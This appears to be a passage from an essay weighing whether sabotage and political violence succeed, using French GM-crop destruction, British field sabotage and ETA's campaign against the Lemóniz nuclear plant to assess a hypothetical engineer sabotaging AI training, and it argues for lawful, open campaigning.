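Kuntz, a plant biologist at a French public research institute, regards the campaign as intimidation that politicians were too weak to resist. He has a stake in the subject, which he acknowledges, but the damage he describes was real. Many of the destroyed trials belonged to public bodies, not to Monsanto. ISAAA's *GM Research Vandalized in Europe* (July 2010) cited his list of more than 70 attacks on academic or government research in four countries. ISAAA, which promotes GM crops, said most of the targets were safety tests.

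INRA, France's national institute for agricultural research, planted a trial of GM vines at Colmar under the supervision of a group that included opponents of GM crops. Activists destroyed it anyway, and after INRA replanted, 65 people uprooted the new vines in August 2010. INRA then abandoned the work. The researchers' account, *"Interactive Technology Assessment" and Beyond*, concludes that some people will always refuse a constructive dialogue. France's last GM field trial, of poplars, ended in 2013 after a minister failed to answer a request to extend it.

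The activists answered the complaint about safety tests by saying that they accepted research in closed laboratories and objected to open fields, from which pollen could spread. But the rice that Bové helped to destroy in 1999 was in a greenhouse. Some effects of a crop on insects or neighbouring plants also show up only outdoors, so the activists were demanding proof of safety while destroying some of the tests that could provide it. An engineer who ruined an AI model could make the same mistake if her colleagues needed that model to study the danger she feared.

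Individual farmers suffered too. In 2006 Bové and about 150 others spoiled 2,000 tons of a farmer's harvested maize with dye, and the farmer fired a gun during the confrontation. In August 2007 a farmer who grew GM maize to feed his pigs killed himself on the day activists planned to demonstrate in his field. Kuntz reports that a leaflet about the demonstration lay beside his body. The leaflet doesn't establish why he died, but a promise of nonviolence does little to reassure a farmer when a crowd is coming to destroy his crop.

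### Why the government banned the maize

The destruction did not deter farmers from growing GM maize. They increased their planting of MON810, which Monsanto had engineered to resist insects, from about 490 hectares in 2005 to 21,200 in 2007, while activists were destroying up to half of the trials. Planting stopped only because the government banned the crop.

Opposition to GM crops also began before the sabotage. Bernard de Raymond (2010), in *Les mobilisations autour des OGM en France, une histoire politique (1987-2008)*, describes how, in 1996, about a hundred scientists called for a moratorium, Greenpeace blocked a shipment of American GM soya, and supermarkets refused to sell GM food without labels. Many Europeans were already anxious about food because of mad cow disease. In February 1997 the French prime minister banned growing a GM maize, four months before anyone uprooted a French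 trial. A new government reversed that decision in November, so early opposition alone did not secure a lasting ban.

Doherty and Hayes describe public opinion in France and Britain as consistently hostile to GM crops. In 2005 an activist who had just won an acquittal said that 70% of French people rejected them. He was not a neutral source, but no government seems to have thought the crops were popular. A panel of fourteen ordinary citizens who studied the question in 1998 was more favourable. They were not opposed in principle and asked mainly for clear rules and independent assessment.

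The ban came through bargaining. After Nicolas Sarkozy won the presidency in 2007, he invited environmental groups to a national consultation. According to Kuntz, they secured a promise to ban GM cultivation before the formal debate began. In January 2008 Bové and fifteen others went on hunger strike to make the government keep that promise, and on the ninth day it agreed to suspend cultivation of MON810. European and French courts later ruled the ban unlawful, but ministers kept renewing it until parliament passed a permanent law in 2014.

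Crop destruction probably helped by keeping the issue in the news and giving the activists something to bargain with. Inf'OGM's *OGM : 20 ans de mobilisations citoyennes* (2017) credits the ban to a broad alliance of environmental, consumer, farming and beekeeping groups, which seems right. Without that alliance, the government would have faced a few thousand lawbreakers and had no particular reason to give in.

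None of this shows that the activists were right about the danger, since a campaign can win on a weak scientific case if enough people already dislike its target. In 2002 the French Academy of Sciences found no objective reason to keep blocking GM crops, and the European Food Safety Authority repeatedly rejected France's case against MON810. The activists' complaints about patents and the power of seed companies did not depend on a health risk, but they concerned economic policy, which Rawls thought an unsuitable subject for civil disobedience.

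#### Britain's anonymous saboteurs

British activists mostly worked at night and hid their identities, and Britain did not get commercial GM crops either. By 2003 they claimed to have damaged 91 of the government's 476 farm-scale trials. In 2004 the government was ready to license a GM maize, but Bayer, which made the maize, gave up on it after months of protests.

So activists can sometimes succeed without giving their names. But the British saboteurs never hid the sabotage itself. They issued press releases, and in Fife they cut large X shapes in the fields and blamed aliens. Because everyone knew that the crops had not simply failed, the attacks could still put pressure on Bayer and the government, which disguised sabotage cannot do.

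### Lemóniz

The electricity company Iberduero began building two reactors at Lemóniz, on the coast near Bilbao, in the early 1970s. Spain was still a dictatorship, and local people had no effective way to refuse the plant. After General Franco died in 1975, opposition to it grew into one of Europe's largest antinuclear movements. In July 1977 well over 100,000 people marched in Bilbao against the plant. ETA, which was fighting for an independent Basque state, attacked the site for the first time that December.

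| Date | Event | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| December 1977 | ETA attacks the police post guarding the site | One ETA member, who died later of his wounds |
| March 1978 | An ETA bomb explodes at a reactor | Two workers |
| 3 June 1979 | Police break up an antinuclear protest in Tudela, Navarre | One protester, Gladys del Estal, shot by a Civil Guard |
| 13 June 1979 | An ETA bomb explodes in the turbine area | One worker |
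| February 1981 | ETA murders José María Ryan, the plant's chief engineer | Ryan |
| May 1982 | ETA murders Ángel Pascual, who was in charge of the project | Pascual |

ETA kidnapped Ryan in January 1981 and gave Iberduero a week to demolish the plant. When the week ended, ETA shot him. Huge crowds protested against the murder, and Basque workers held a general strike. Construction stopped, and officials were still trying to restart it when ETA killed Pascual. Construction never properly resumed.

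In 1984 Spain's new Socialist government confirmed the halt as part of a national energy plan. A 1994 law made it permanent. Electricity customers paid the owners of the cancelled reactors more than €4 billion in compensation through a charge on their bills that lasted until 2015.

#### Whether the violence stopped the plant

Money and energy policy could plausibly explain the halt at Lemóniz instead. Demand for electricity had grown more slowly than planners expected, and Spanish power companies were deep in debt. The 1984 plan also halted three reactors elsewhere in Spain, where ETA had not waged a campaign of murder, so Lemóniz's second reactor might well have been halted even without ETA's campaign.

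The first reactor is harder to explain that way. It was nearly finished, and the government let companies complete reactors at Trillo and Vandellós that they had started years later. Abandoning Lemóniz on cost alone would have been strange. It differed from those plants in the scale of local opposition and the danger of working there. Construction had also stopped before the Socialists took office. Fear was therefore probably a major cause, though nobody can say whether it would have been enough without the marches or the surplus of generating capacity.

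The killings fail every test of justification used here. The workers and engineers were doing lawful jobs and attacking nobody, so they were not liable to be killed, whatever their deaths achieved. The risk of an accident at a plant that had not yet opened was far from enough to make murder proportionate. By the time ETA murdered Ryan, Basques could vote for the Spanish parliament and had an elected government of their own, so opponents of the plant still had lawful means. ETA claimed responsibility for its attacks, but the killers hid from the courts.

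### What the two campaigns had in common

The targets of both campaigns faced widespread opposition from the start, which the saboteurs had not created. In France, a minister could see that banning the maize would be popular even if most people did not approve of uprooting it. At Lemóniz, many people who detested ETA also opposed the reactors, so the government could abandon the plant without making an unpopular decision.

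Both targets were also tied to one place. Iberduero could not move its half-built power station away from the Basque coast, and the French campaign was against maize grown in France. In each case, a single government could end the project. Once it did, no rival could open the Lemóniz plant or grow MON810 in French fields.

Those conditions help peaceful campaigns just as much. In November 1978 Austrians voted narrowly against opening a finished nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, and it has never operated. Its opponents had public support, a fixed target and a government that would accept the result, and they won without bombings. Sabotage is hardest to justify as a last resort where those three conditions hold.

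### AI development can move

The first condition is partly met for AI. Most Americans in recent polls think AI is developing too fast, though few name it among their main political concerns. The other two conditions are harder to meet because companies can train AI models in more than one country, and no single government can stop them all.

Only part of the activity targeted by the French crop campaign was tied to France. French researchers and companies moved trials to Britain and Argentina, according to Ricroch and colleagues. Britain, where activists had once wrecked dozens of trials, has since become one of Europe's more welcoming countries for this research. France also continues to import GM animal feed. The campaign was still a victory for anyone who wanted to protect French farming, but it would have been a failure for someone who believed that developing GM crops anywhere would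 kill everybody.

The AI engineer is in the second position, because a model that could cause human extinction would be just as dangerous if a company trained it abroad. Other developers would do the work she stopped, undoing much of whatever her sabotage gained, and her employer might also move its most sensitive work to another country.

Training the most advanced AI models takes enormous data centres that companies cannot move, and a government that controls several of them could slow development considerably. That makes a ban more practical for AI than for ordinary software, if something pushes governments to agree to one.

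### A labour movement against automation

In *Automation and its Discontents* (*Philosophy of AI*), Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) suggest that workers who lose their jobs to AI could be a different source of political pressure. They think preventing extinction may require a lasting, enforceable ban on advanced AI research, and that these workers could push for one.

Sterri and Skjelbred begin with a proposal by three other philosophers, Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, to allow AI accidents to happen and use them to win support for a ban. The two doubt that it is right to let people come to serious harm for an uncertain goal, and they also doubt that the plan would work. A company could dismiss a small accident as a fault it had fixed, a very large one might come too late, and a dangerous model might behave well until nobody could stop it.

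Job losses would be harder to explain away. If AI replaced workers quickly in many countries at once, unions would share a grievance and could coordinate across borders better than a small group of safety specialists. Small businesses might join them. But if the change were gradual, some workers would find new jobs, governments would calm others with concessions, and many would blame themselves for not retraining.

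Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that, in the short run, campaigners might support faster automation and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as a universal basic income, so that workers become angry enough to act. They admit that this is ethically dubious, but argue that society normally allows firms to replace workers with machines. They also accept that mass unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power, raise the risk of war and leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI.

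The plan also has a problem with secrecy. People who had encouraged automation could hardly lead a protest against it, so one group would have to speed it up while another organised its victims. Sterri and Skjelbred recognise that the plan might collapse if the public found out. It would deserve to collapse, because the organisers would be deceiving the workers they claimed to represent.

Their main idea doesn't depend on that part. Workers may turn against AI even if nobody deliberately makes their situation worse, and a movement spread across many countries could press several governments at once, which no saboteur can do. The French campaign is somewhat encouraging, because a farmers' union helped turn an environmental complaint into one about livelihoods and corporate power.

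It also suggests that such a movement might win limits on the use of AI without stopping its development. A worker who fears for her job wants employers to stop using AI, and has less reason to care whether a laboratory trains a stronger model that it does not sell. Politicians could satisfy her with limits on use, much as France banned the growing of GM maize while importing GM feed. Sterri and Skjelbred themselves warn that such limits would let research continue and make the eventual release more dangerous.

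Timing is the other weak point, because AI could become dangerous before it replaces many workers. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that investors will want profitable products along the way, so large job losses should come first. That is plausible, but a company could use its best model for its own research long before selling it.

If they are right about how a ban could come about, secretly ruining a training run might even make one less likely. They expect sudden job losses to bring workers together, and delaying the next model would spread those losses over a longer period. The engineer could do more for a labour movement by speaking openly, within the law, about which jobs she expects AI to replace and how soon.
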